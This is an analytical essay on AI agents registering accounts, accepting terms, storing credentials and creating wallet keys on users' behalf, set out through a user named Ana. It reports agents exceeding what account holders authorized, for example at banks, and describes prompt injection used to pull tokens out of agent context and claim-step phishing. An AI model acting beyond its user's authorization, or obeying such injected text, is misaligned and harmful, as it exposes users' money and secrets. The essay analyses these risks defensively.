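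Signing in to Stripe may have been Ana's last decision, apart from accepting Cloudflare's terms. Nothing had happened yet, so she could still refuse everything, but she couldn't have known which companies the agent would choose. Cloudflare counts this as an advantage because she doesn't need to know the catalogue or provide any input. The catalogue works as a kind of destination list, since the agent can sign up this way only with companies on it. But the platform draws up that list, and Cloudflare describes it as long and growing.

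If the user hasn't linked a payment method to Stripe, the agent prompts her for one. The agent never sees the card number; Stripe gives the service a payment token instead. The default cap is $100 a month for each provider, so an agent that signed up with five providers could spend up to $500 a month.

Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to take the same role as Stripe. The maker of a coding agent could open a Cloudflare account for a user with a single request. Her sign-in to the coding agent would then replace a sign-up with Cloudflare, perhaps months after she last typed a password, and she may never have understood that her sign-in could be used this way.

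Both Cloudflare's protocol and auth.md's provider route therefore ask existing customers for approval but can skip this step for new ones. This makes sense as a defence against theft, because an existing account may contain something worth stealing and a new one is empty. As a rule about consent, it is backwards, because existing customers have already decided to deal with the company and people without an account haven't.

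The designs also differ in how much Ana can still stop when she finally gets to decide:

| Design | When a person decides | What a refusal still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes in a key | When she opens the account, and again when she hands over the key | The account and the agent's access |
| OAuth consent screen | On the service's own page | The agent's access |
| auth.md, anonymous start | When she types the code | Wider permissions |
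| auth.md, email first | When she types the code | Any use of the account |
| Firecrawl's agent sign-up | When she answers the email | Use beyond the free credits, and with the blocking link any further use |
| Provider vouches (ID-JAG) | When the agent or its provider asks her, if either does | The account and the agent's access |
| Platform opens the account | When she signs in to the platform and accepts the service's terms | Everything, but at sign-in she doesn't know which services the agent will choose |

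### Is an unclaimed account harmless?

One argument for registering first is that an unclaimed account can do very little. Ana's agent gets 50 credits or read-only access, the service bears the cost, and the account lapses if she ignores it. A pasted key may have full powers from the start, so a restricted one is safer in that respect. Ana also sees a working price tracker before she decides whether the service is worth an account, so her approval can be better informed than one given before a trial.

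But those limits on what the account can do don't restrict what the agent sends to the service. To collect prices, the agent has to tell the service which shops and products Ana is following, and a read-only token permits all of those requests. If she is doing this for a business, the list may be worth far more than the free credits. Letting the account expire doesn't undo that disclosure. WorkOS recommends that services log the registration, any request to claim it (with the email address) and its expiry, so a record of the unclaimed account can remain after the account is gone.

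Abandoned accounts are mostly a problem for the service, but they can also affect the user. At the suggested limit of 100 anonymous registrations an hour, a service could collect 2,400 unclaimed accounts a day. WorkOS tells services to mark the claim as expired when its time runs out, but its steps for expiry don't include deleting what the agent stored. If the agent put Ana's price history in the account, she may lose access to it while the service still has a copy. If nobody told her about the account, she won't know to ask the service to delete it.

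The timing also affects her choice. Under Firecrawl's scheme, the agent asks Ana to confirm after the credits have run out, when the price tracker has just stopped working and one click would restart it. If the agent had asked at the start, she could have compared this service with another, or with using none. She can still refuse, but she would then lose a price tracker that was working an hour ago.

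The most serious risk is that a user claims an account she never asked for. Suppose a stranger enters Ana's email address in Firecrawl's public sign-up and names the agent "Research Assistant". Ana uses an assistant and the name sounds plausible, so she confirms the key when Firecrawl emails her. The stranger now holds a key with the full limits of her plan. Firecrawl advises users to block any key they did not authorise, but Ana may not know whether her agent requested this one if it signs up for services by itself.

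A stranger could attack the auth.md claim step in a similar way. His agent registers anonymously, starts a claim with Ana's email address and receives the code and the link. He sends her both in a message that appears to come from her own assistant. She signs in at the real service and types the code, and his agent receives a token that lets it act on her authority. WorkOS has the service check that the signed-in user matches the email address. That check is meant to stop someone who intercepts the code from claiming the agent for himself, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the stranger supplied Ana's address. The attack would be harder if Ana had to read the code back to the agent, because she would have to send it to the stranger, although people do fall for that too.

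WorkOS tells services to give unclaimed agents only permissions suited to exploration, and to keep sensitive operations for agents that a person has claimed. If the data belongs to individual users, it says services should turn off anonymous registration and require the claim first. It considers anonymous registration suitable for resources that belong to an organization, where no single person has to be the owner. It also argues that without a limited first stage, a service must either lock an agent out or trust it fully.

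This is a sensible way to limit damage at the service, and requiring the claim first prevents an account from being used before anyone has approved it. It doesn't address what the agent discloses, since the email option begins with the agent giving the service the email address. It also doesn't stop a stranger from sending Ana a code. The service makes the choice, and it may prefer the option with the fewest steps if it wants more customers. WorkOS says it released the protocol to help services that want agents to adopt them, which gives those services a reason to keep registration short.

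Ana's host has no such interest in the sign-up, and it can ask for her approval before the registration request leaves her laptop, whichever design the service has chosen. She could then decide whether to share her email address before it is sent. She could also compare any later email or code with what she had approved. A request to confirm a sign-up she had approved ten minutes earlier would make sense, but she would have a reason to press "block" if she hadn't approved one.

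The host has to recognise a registration before it can ask the user to approve it. Services that follow auth.md publish their registration address in a standard place, so a host could look up the address and hold any request sent there until the user answers. Firecrawl uses its own sign-up scheme, so a host would need a separate rule for it and for every other service with a private scheme. Knowing the address won't help if the agent writes a script that sends the request and the host sees only the command to run the script. The host would then have to inspect the script's traffic as it leaves the machine.

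## Accepting terms and giving out a person's identity

If Ana's host catches the registration and she says yes, the sign-up still needs the service's permission. The user has to agree to be bound by the service's terms and to be named to it as the customer, and the service has to agree to deal with a program instead of a person.

Sometimes an agent has both the user's permission and the service's. For example, according to the investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze (2026), American Express is an authorized connection in Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, so users can grant, limit and revoke access. If a customer gives an agent her bank password when the bank forbids it, the agent has only her permission. The agent that signed Ana up had only the service's permission, because the service invited agents to register but nobody had asked Ana. An agent can also have neither. CBS News' *AI agents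 are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which recounts an Axios investigation from late October 2026, mentions an AI that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder.

### What an acceptance proves

Ana's agent accepted the terms for her before the service had sent a link to them, so the agent may not have seen them either. The sample request in Firecrawl's documentation already has the field set to "true", so an agent that copies the sample accepts the terms by default. The reply also gives the "sponsor status" of Ana, the sponsor, as "pending".

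In a dispute, that request would prove only that some program sent Ana's email address and the word "true", and a stranger could have sent the same request. If she later clicks "Confirm & Link Key", the company has much better evidence, because the click probably came from someone who can read her email. But neither of the two links in Firecrawl's email leads to the terms, so her click shows that she wanted the key but very little about what she knew of the contract.

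Cloudflare requires a person to accept its terms. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, counts this among the few moments where human approval is "legally or financially necessary". The rule gives Cloudflare evidence that a person took part and had a chance to read the terms, but not that she read them. It covers only Cloudflare's terms, so a person who accepts them hasn't agreed to the terms of the other companies in the catalogue that the agent chooses from.

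Moritz Kremer, an executive at the identity company Signicat, thinks a provider that builds for agents can no longer treat acceptance of terms as a sign of what the customer intends. "The link is broken," he said at a webinar covered in Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding*. He is right when software accepts the terms, but acceptance was already a weak sign of intent because, long before agents, people accepted terms without reading them. Signicat is developing a product to repair the link.

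### Contracts that software makes

American law has allowed software to make contracts for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Similarly, under E-SIGN, a federal law of 2000, a contract isn't invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

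Ana therefore can't get out of the contract just by showing that no human clicked anything. (For the same reason, PPC Land probably goes too far in calling a human's acceptance legally necessary.) But she has two other objections that section 14 doesn't remove.

A user can deny that she accepted the terms. Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the company may prove in any way. If a stranger typed her email address, it was not her act. If her own assistant sent the request from her laptop, under settings she chose, the company has a good argument. UETA's official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for its results. However, the drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that artificial intelligence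 might produce programs that act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition. A program that reorders printer ink when stocks run low fits what they had in mind better than an agent that picks a company its user has never heard of. It is still unsettled how far a user is responsible for an agent that exceeds her instructions.

Ana can also argue that she never agreed to these particular terms. Section 14 leaves the content of the contract to ordinary law, which usually requires reasonable notice. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court in New York refused to bind people who had downloaded free software to licence terms they could have found only by scrolling past the download button. *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), from the same court, is closer to Ana's case. Verio's software queried a database every day, and each reply came with terms attached. Verio argued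 that it saw the terms only after it had received the data. The court held Verio to them anyway, because it knew the terms and kept querying the database.

Ana's agent also received the terms with the first reply and kept using the key. But Verio admitted that it knew the terms, while Ana never saw the link. If an employee had received the link, the law would usually treat his knowledge as his employer's. It is an open question whether the law would also treat Ana as knowing about a line of text that a language model received.

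If Ana confirms the key knowing roughly what it is, and then uses it, she will find it hard to deny that she has a contract. If she ignores the email, the company's claim against her looks weak, and little money is at stake. The case is harder if her agent starts a paid plan without telling her. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo a mistake she made in dealing with a company's software if the software gave her no chance to correct it, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake made by her own software.

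### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon objected to Perplexity's shopping agent even though users had agreed to its use. The agent is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of entering customer accounts covertly and ignoring repeated requests to stop. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026, finding "strong evidence" of a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

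The judge built on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that permission from Facebook's users did not entitle another company to keep accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stay out. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and needs both the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to be in the building.

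On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's Comet agent, concluding that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The court relied on how Comet works, which Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) describes. The agent takes screenshots of the user's own browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return. The browser communicates with Amazon, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

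The court decided only who was entering Amazon's site. It did not decide that a user's permission is enough or that Amazon must let agents in, and a user who counts as the visitor may also be the one who breaks Amazon's rules. The judges read the hacking law narrowly partly because a broad reading could expose individual users to criminal liability. They also limited the ruling to the facts before them. If an agent runs in its developer's data centre and contacts the shop from there, a court could well decide that the developer is the visitor.

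The suit continues in the lower court. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. On 1 December the judge narrowed the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

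### Bank customers who share a login

After the August ruling, Mondaq suggested companies that want to control agents may have to rely on their terms of service and on technical barriers. Large American banks have used both. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup do not let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials. Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week, his firm stops unauthorized agents from moving client money. Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk. All four banks still let customers share data through approved connections that can read an account but not move money.

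Axios reported that major banks were detecting outside agents in customer accounts. Its reporter told CBS News that in many cases customers had given the agents a username and password, and that the agents were largely following instructions. She had also found activity that appeared to go beyond what customers had authorized. Sacks replied that sharing a password this way might violate a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack. That seems right when the agent followed instructions, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent did something she never asked for.

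The banks have a real security problem, because an agent with a customer's password looks to the bank exactly like the customer, can do everything she can and leaves no separate record. They also have a commercial motive. An agent could move savings from a checking account that pays about 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% or more, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

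Several banks have also rewritten their terms so that customers bear the losses. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) warns that from 24 November the bank may treat an agent's requests "as if they came directly from you". According to *Bankerna*, by the Swedish outlet Realtid, the new section makes customers liable even when the agent exceeds its instructions. They must withdraw its authority in time, keep proof and produce it on request, and they remain liable until the bank has been told. A spokesperson explained that customers can withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. This is a fair reason to require notice. But Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carried on.

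Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for human helpers. Under its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective in May, a customer authorizes all actions her representatives take, "including those you did not want or intend". Each human delegate gets a separate username and password, and the bank may offer tools that restrict a delegate to viewing. A customer whose agent logs in with her own password is liable for its actions but has neither of these controls.

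Customers accept the November terms by continuing to use the service. If Ana banked with Wells Fargo and her agent logged in on 25 November to check a balance, the bank could argue that the agent, by logging in, accepted on her behalf the clause that makes her liable for the agent.

Other companies have adopted similar terms. From January 2027, Chase customers who give an agent access authorize everything it does, even though the bank forbids them to share their logins. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi holds customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, but doesn't apply this rule to its own AI tools. Target treats purchases by agents as authorized by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

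Courts may not enforce all of these terms. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* points out that a contractual warning does not by itself make customers responsible for every loss. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose through unauthorized transfers, in many cases to $50 if they report a stolen password promptly, and a bank can't use a contract to remove that protection. But when a customer has given someone her password, the law generally treats that person's transfers as authorized, even if they exceed what she allowed, until she tells the bank that they no longer are. If courts treat an agent the same way, Wells Fargo's rule about agents that exceed their instructions changes little. Citi's rule about hacking is more doubtful, because the customer gave her password to the agent and not to the thief. According to National Law Review, regulators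 have privately indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying.

### How many people would allow it

Few consumers say they would let an agent act in their name. In August 2026, Sapio Research surveyed 4,050 consumers and 450 financial providers in nine European markets for Signicat, which sells digital identity and fraud prevention services. According to Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* (2026), only 15% of the consumers would trust AI to use their digital identity and 14% would let it sign an application. Only 6% would let it open a savings account from start to finish, although 44% would let it compare options. Among the providers, 95% plan to support applications from authorized agents.

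The sponsor has an interest in the result, since distrust of agents is a reason to buy identity checks. Also, only 19% of the consumers had heard of AI that can act on a person's behalf, so most were answering about something unfamiliar. Their answers may change once they have used it. The bank customers who handed over their passwords evidently felt differently.

A more worrying finding, reported by Biometric Update, is that 43% of respondents thought the AI provider would be liable if an application went wrong. European customers have different contracts and laws, but an American who shared a bank login while believing this would be mistaken about the terms of Wells Fargo, Chase and Citi.

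## Storing credentials

A bank customer who gives an agent her password for one errand has clearly agreed to let the agent use it, since the errand requires it. But she usually doesn't say what should happen to the password afterwards, and her agreement to its use doesn't imply that the agent may keep it.

### Permission to get a key and permission to keep it

Suppose Ana pastes the API key for her weather service account into the chat so that her assistant can download last year's rainfall figures. If the assistant saves the key and uses it the following week for a different project, it has gone beyond what she agreed to, even if she would have said yes if asked.

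Sometimes a request implies storing the key. If Ana writes "sign me up for this data service and update the page every night", the agent has to store the key for the nightly job. But she hasn't said where to store it, which programs may read it, or whether the agent may use it for anything besides the price tracker.

Services that ask for approval mostly ask about something other than storage. Migma, a service for sending email campaigns, has a claim step like the one in auth.md. This step shows the user the agent's name and the permissions the agent has requested. After she approves, the agent receives its key only once. An agent that didn't save the key would have to register again, so her approval must cover some storage. That is the best argument for treating permission to sign up and permission to store credentials as one, but it only justifies storage for as long as the job needs the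 key. Migma lets the agent choose where to store the key, but advises keeping it out of chats, logs, shell history (the computer's record of typed commands) and shared files on remote machines.

A service that the user has never dealt with may decide, instead of the user, whether the agent has to store a long-lived secret. WorkOS lets each service choose whether agents receive a short-lived access token or an API key, which WorkOS describes as "durable, persisted by the agent".

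### Where the secret can go

The worst place to store a credential is the model's conversation. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where a pasted key can end up: the chat history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, error messages and code that the model writes. Migma advertises that its keys never pass through chat, but they do if the model collects them with an ordinary tool call, as Ana's agent did.

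Keys also get into conversations by accident. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that combine instructions for a model with program code. They ran the 3,156 most suspicious ones in containers with fake credentials and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 were careless and 83 were malicious. The careless skills had 1,371 faults, of which 1,007 involved exposed output, typically from a debugging line the developer forgot to remove. Printing a token on the developer's own screen is a minor lapse in an ordinary program, but a host passes printed output to the model, and an instruction hidden in a web page can then get the model to reveal the token. Many of these leaks might never reach an outsider, because Chen and colleagues count as a leak any exposure that the skill neither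 declared nor needed.

Storing a key in a plain configuration file is common, and it keeps the key out of the conversation until something reads the file. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, finds that many frameworks steer developers towards unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts, often from such a file. An audit described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, found keys in start-up scripts, project files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. According to Auth0, which sells sign-in software, OpenClaw keeps its tokens for all connected services in one file, and every skill, or add-on, has the same access. A bad calendar skill could then take the key to the user's code.

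macOS, Windows and most desktop versions of Linux have a keychain, an encrypted store that normally opens when the user logs in. Someone who steals the disk without the login password gets only scrambled data. Protection against other programs on the same login is less even. macOS can restrict an entry to named programs and ask the user when a different one wants it, while on Windows and Linux a program running under her login can often read an entry without a prompt. Even on a Mac, if the agent saves the key with the system's command-line tool, macOS normally trusts that tool afterwards, so a later script can use it to fetch the key.

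A managed vault is a server that stores encrypted secrets, checks which program is making a request and gives it only the secret it is entitled to. The owner can cut off one program without affecting the others, and the vault can record each request. But a vault puts many people's secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained access to secrets stored for its users' applications. It advised the affected users to replace their secrets, although the disclosure did not establish that the intruder had taken all of them. The earlier problem also returns if the vault gives a secret to the agent, because the secret may then appear in the conversation.

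A broker avoids this by using the secret on the agent's behalf. In the design from *Caging the Agents*, the agent sends its request, without a key, to a small program running beside it, which adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. The program can also block requests to unapproved destinations and limit how many the agent sends. Anthropic describes a similar proxy, which fetches the user's tokens from a vault and calls the outside service, so the host never has the tokens either. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) explain in *CapSeal* that a broker lets an agent use a key without being able to reveal it.

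Kenney and colleagues tested a broker sold by their own company, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, they ran code in its sandbox and searched for the key in the program's settings, in 12 usual storage locations and in the requests the program prepared. They didn't find it, but a request to GitHub, the site the key belonged to, still succeeded. Three websites that repeat whatever a visitor sends them received no key, and OpenAI's server rejected a request because it contained no key. All 16 checks had the expected security result. One connection, to an economic data service, failed because the broker put the key in a part of the request that the service doesn't check for keys.

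The seller ran this small test, which left out redirects that could in principle carry a key to another site. A more important limit, which applies to any broker, is that an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key but can still ask the broker to use it. Kenney and colleagues rate the danger of a key with excessive permissions at 20 out of 25 without their broker and 15 with it. These are their own estimates, but the small improvement is plausible because a key that allows deleting data can still be used to do so through a broker.

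Ana's data service sends the new key in its reply to the sign-up, so a broker would also have to be in place by then to remove the key before the model receives it.

| Place | What a leak exposes | What the host could ask Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The key, in copies that nobody can count | "This looks like an API key. Remove it before sending?" |
| Plain file | Every key in the file, to any program on her login, and to everyone if she publishes the folder | "Save this key unencrypted, where your other programs can read it?" |
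| Keychain | Little if someone steals the disk; the key if another program can read the entry | "Keep this key on your laptop for the price tracker until 6 November?" |
| Managed vault | One key if the agent leaks it; perhaps thousands if someone breaks into the vault | "Let this company hold the key and give it to the price tracker?" |
| Broker | Use of the account while an attacker controls the agent; the key only if the broker itself is breached | "Let the price tracker collect data through this account until 6 November?" |

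Ana can answer the last question without technical knowledge because it is about what the agent will do. The question about the plain file requires her to judge a technical risk that the host's developer understands better than she does. If a keychain or broker is available, the host should use it and ask her about the purpose and the end date.

### When a tool asks for a secret

The Model Context Protocol has rules for elicitations, which are requests for information that a server (a program that offers tools to an agent) makes to the user in the middle of a job. In form mode, the host displays a form and passes the answers to the server. In URL mode, the host sends the user to a web page and never receives what she types there.

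*Elicitation*, in the Model Context Protocol specification dated 28 July 2026, states that servers "MUST NOT" use a form to ask for secrets, for example a payment credential, a password, an access token or an API key. Servers "MUST use URL mode" for these. Both rules are mandatory, whereas approval of tool calls is only recommended ("SHOULD"). Servers may use forms to request names, email addresses and usernames, provided the user can review and decline.

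If Ana's agent used a tool that needed an existing API key, URL mode would work like this:

1. The agent calls the tool. The server replies that it needs input and supplies a web address with a short explanation.
2. The host shows Ana which server is asking and the full address. It must not load the page in advance, or open it without her explicit consent.
3. If she agrees, the page opens in a browser window that neither the host nor the model can inspect.
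4. She types the key into the page, and the server stores it under her identity.
5. The host repeats the tool call, and the server uses the stored key.

The server must not send the key back to the host, so it acts as a broker for its own tools. It must also check that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent started the request. Otherwise, a stranger could trick Ana with his own link, as he could in auth.md's claim step.

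In the protocol, Ana's "yes" at step 2 means only that she agreed to open a page, and the host receives no direct report of whether she finished. By step 5 the server is keeping her key for later requests, and the rules for URL mode set no time limit on that. A careful server would use the page to ask her whether it may store the key. The host can't ask on the server's behalf, because the separation that hides her key from the agent also hides the page from the host.

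The two rules also apply only to a server's requests for input. They don't cover a model that writes "please paste your key here" in the chat, or a service that sends a new key straight to the agent. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents, is stricter when URL mode isn't available. The agent must then find another safe method or give up, and it must not put secrets obtained this way into the model's context.

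### How long a stolen key works

A thief can use a copied credential until it expires or someone revokes it. Suppose Ana's service issues a credential at noon on 1 October. The table shows how long a stolen copy would work, assuming the service applies a revocation immediately.

| What happens | One-hour token | 30-day key | Key with no expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies it at 12:20 that day and nobody notices | 40 minutes | 29 days, 23 hours and 40 minutes | Indefinitely |
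| The same, but Ana revokes it two days after the theft | 40 minutes | 2 days | 2 days |
| Someone finds it in an old file on 5 November | No time, as it has expired | No time, as it has expired | Indefinitely |

If the theft is equally likely at any moment of the credential's life, the thief has on average half an hour with the token and 15 days with the 30-day key, which is 720 times as long. For the key with no expiry, everything depends on someone noticing. (Firecrawl's five-day deadline would end an unconfirmed key sooner.)

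People often don't notice that a credential has leaked, or don't revoke it. In January 2026, GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, retested leaked credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) attributes this to fear of breaking running systems. GitGuardian sells help with this problem, and many of the keys belong to businesses rather than individuals, but Ana is unlikely to be more diligent than a business with a security team.

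The one-hour figure depends on what else the thief finds. An agent that works for longer than an hour needs a way to get new tokens, usually a refresh token that lasts much longer. If the access token and refresh token are in the same file, the thief can keep renewing access too. The Model Context Protocol's rules therefore require services to replace the refresh token regularly for programs that can't securely store a secret of their own, such as Ana's assistant. According to the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), hosts and servers "MUST implement secure token storage", but services only "SHOULD issue short-lived access tokens", so a service can issue tokens that last a year and still comply.

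Short-lived tokens can also keep working after they are revoked. WorkOS explains that a service can check a token without a network request by verifying its signature and expiry time. A service that does only this will accept a revoked token until it expires. That is tolerable for a one-hour token, but it would make the "revoke" button nearly useless for a 30-day token, so the service would need to check with the issuer each time.

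A token's permissions matter as well as its duration, since a program can empty an account in far less than an hour. Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with the token. If Ana's token can only read prices, the thief gets 40 minutes of price data. An API key that can also upgrade her plan could cost her a lot of money in the same 40 minutes. The names of permissions don't always make clear what they allow. Migma warns that its "campaign:write" permission lets an agent send campaigns as well as create them.

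The price tracker runs at night, when Ana isn't there to sign in again, so a long-lived secret has to be stored somewhere. It is better for a broker to hold it and for the agent to have, at most, a token for the current job.

### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave each registered agent an API key and stored the keys in its own database. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained a key to the database. This is normal for the database product Moltbook used, as long as the owner also sets rules about which records each visitor may see, but Moltbook hadn't set them.

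Wiz queried the database for a few agents and received their keys. An outsider with one of these keys could post and send messages as the agent. In total, the database exposed 1.5 million keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The agents' records also contained the tokens used to claim ownership of the agents.

Some of the private messages contained working credentials for other companies' services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. It is unclear whether agents shared these on their own, because Wiz also found that people could easily post as agents. Someone who let an agent join Moltbook had accepted a risk to a Moltbook account, but anyone who obtains a leaked OpenAI key can run up charges on the owner's OpenAI account. The owner would not have learned from the Moltbook registration that the key might end up in a message there.

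Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC, and Moltbook made the first fix at 23:29. More gaps turned up, including one that still let strangers edit posts, and Moltbook closed the last at 1:00 the next morning. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but its account doesn't show whether anyone else had copied the keys. Its timeline lists when Moltbook closed the tables but doesn't include any replacement of the keys inside them. A key copied before then would work until Moltbook cancelled it, and only OpenAI or the account's owner could cancel an OpenAI key. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, so an owner replacing every key as a precaution might have had dozens to replace.

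### Ending access when the work is done

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in published code. After they reported keys that developers had written into their skills, most of the developers removed them. But the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code, which don't update when the original changes. As with the key in Ana's text file, only the service that issued a key could cancel it.

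The word "delete" adds to the confusion because it can mean revoking a key or only removing a copy of it. Migma lists agents' keys on its settings page beside the user's own, and deleting one there revokes it, so the agent loses access immediately. Deleting the same key from a project folder removes the agent's copy, but anyone who has stolen the key can still use it.

Revoking a token may also not be enough to end an agent's access. If Ana cancels a token in WorkOS's system but leaves the agent's registration active, the agent can use its signed statement to get a new one. She has to end the registration as well, and close the account separately if she no longer wants it.

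It is also hard to tell when a task is over. If the host revoked every key when Ana closed the assistant, the price tracker would fail that night. The host could instead record each credential when the agent receives it, noting the service, the purpose, where it is stored and an end date. Shortly before that date, it could ask Ana whether she still needs the credential. Kenney and colleagues recommend a similar inventory for companies. Each project should have its own key, so that Ana can revoke one without breaking the other projects.

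When Ana says she is finished, the host should have the service revoke the key, send a harmless request to check that the service now refuses it, and only then delete the local copy. An agent that deletes the local copy first may lose the only record of which key it was using. Ana would then see six similar keys on a settings page and be unable to tell which one to cancel.

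## Creating wallet keys and giving them power to spend

Unlike an API key, the private key to Ana's wallet has no issuer that could cancel it. Her agent made it on the laptop in well under a second, in three steps:

1. The script asks the operating system for 256 random bits and reads them as a number between 1 and about 1.16 × 10^77. This number is the private key.
2. The script calculates the public key. Ethereum's rules fix a starting point on a mathematical curve and a way of adding points on that curve. If the private key is *k*, the public key is the sum of *k* copies of the starting point. Repeated doubling gives the answer in a few hundred additions, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the answer to *k*.
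3. The script hashes the public key and keeps the last 20 bytes as the address.

The laptop can do all of this offline. There is no register of keys, so the wallet's safety depends on a number that nobody else can guess. A badly written script might derive the key from the time of day in seconds. A thief would then have only 86,400 possibilities to try, even though the key would look as random as any other. An agent therefore shouldn't write its own key generator when the host can supply a tested one.

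Many wallet programs calculate a series of private keys from one seed phrase, usually a list of 12 or 24 words. To add an account to Ana's existing wallet, the agent may need her phrase, which also controls every other account in the series. The agent would then get access to all the money in the old accounts, even though the new one is empty.

### Does an empty wallet need approval?

There is a good argument for letting an agent generate a new key without asking. Doing so is free, involves no other company and doesn't commit Ana to anything. A thief who stole the key to an empty wallet would get no money. Ana would also have only a random number to judge, so the host may as well wait to ask for her approval until there is money to protect.

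This is fine for the first minute of the wallet's life, but the key and the address may last much longer.

Anyone who knows the wallet's address can send money to it without any further decision by Ana. The agent might put the address on her web page for donations, or give it to a company for refunds. The same private key controls the same address on other networks that use Ethereum's type of account, so a wallet that is empty on one network may hold money on another.

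The key can also be lost before any money arrives. Suppose the agent generates it inside a temporary container, and the host deletes the container when the session ends. A week later, Ana finds the address in her chat history and sends $50 to it. The payment goes through as usual, but nobody can ever spend the money because the key is gone.

A leaked private key puts future deposits at risk, even if the wallet is empty when the key leaks. If the script that creates the key prints it and a log keeps a copy, a thief who reads the log can run a program that watches the address and takes the money when it arrives, perhaps months later.

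The wallet can also compromise Ana's privacy. Its address doesn't name her, but the agent might publish it beside her name or attach it to an account under her email address. Because the ledger is public, anyone who connects the address to Ana can see every payment the wallet has made and will make. Funding the wallet can also reveal the link. Ana's $50 came from an account she already had, so anyone who knows that account is hers can follow the money to the new address and on to the data service.

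The argument also underestimates what an empty wallet can do. Signing is only a calculation and needs no money. Some websites accept a wallet's signature as a login. With many tokens, the key can sign a message that lets another address take tokens from the wallet, and if the message has no early expiry date, it still works when tokens arrive later. Recording a transaction on the ledger does cost a fee, but someone else can pay it. Lee (2026), in *ERC-4337*, a developer's retrospective on programmable wallets, estimates that sponsors covered the fees for roughly 90–99% of monthly activity on the 26 networks in its figures. (Developers often choose this kind of wallet because they want to pay their users' fees, so the share is unusually high.)

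A key can be created without asking Ana first if the host generates it, stores it somewhere safe and durable without printing it, and tells her it exists. The host should also prevent anything from being signed with the key, and the address from being published, until she has approved a use for the wallet. If the host can't do all of this, it should ask her before the agent creates the key.

### Creation, funding and delegation

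Ana could approve the wallet when the agent creates it, or later when she puts money in. The amount she puts in limits what she can lose, because anyone with the key to a separate wallet holding $50 can take only that $50.

Instead of funding a new wallet, Ana can use delegation, which keeps her money in her own account and lets another key spend some of it. This avoids leaving a balance in a forgotten wallet. But the new key gives access to an account that may hold thousands of dollars, so her protection depends on the limits attached to the key.

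Ana's assistant skipped two of these points, creation and funding, by using an older delegation, her host's connection to her digital dollars. If the host had asked her about every new wallet but let the agent use this connection freely, most of her money would have been exposed.

### Who can sign

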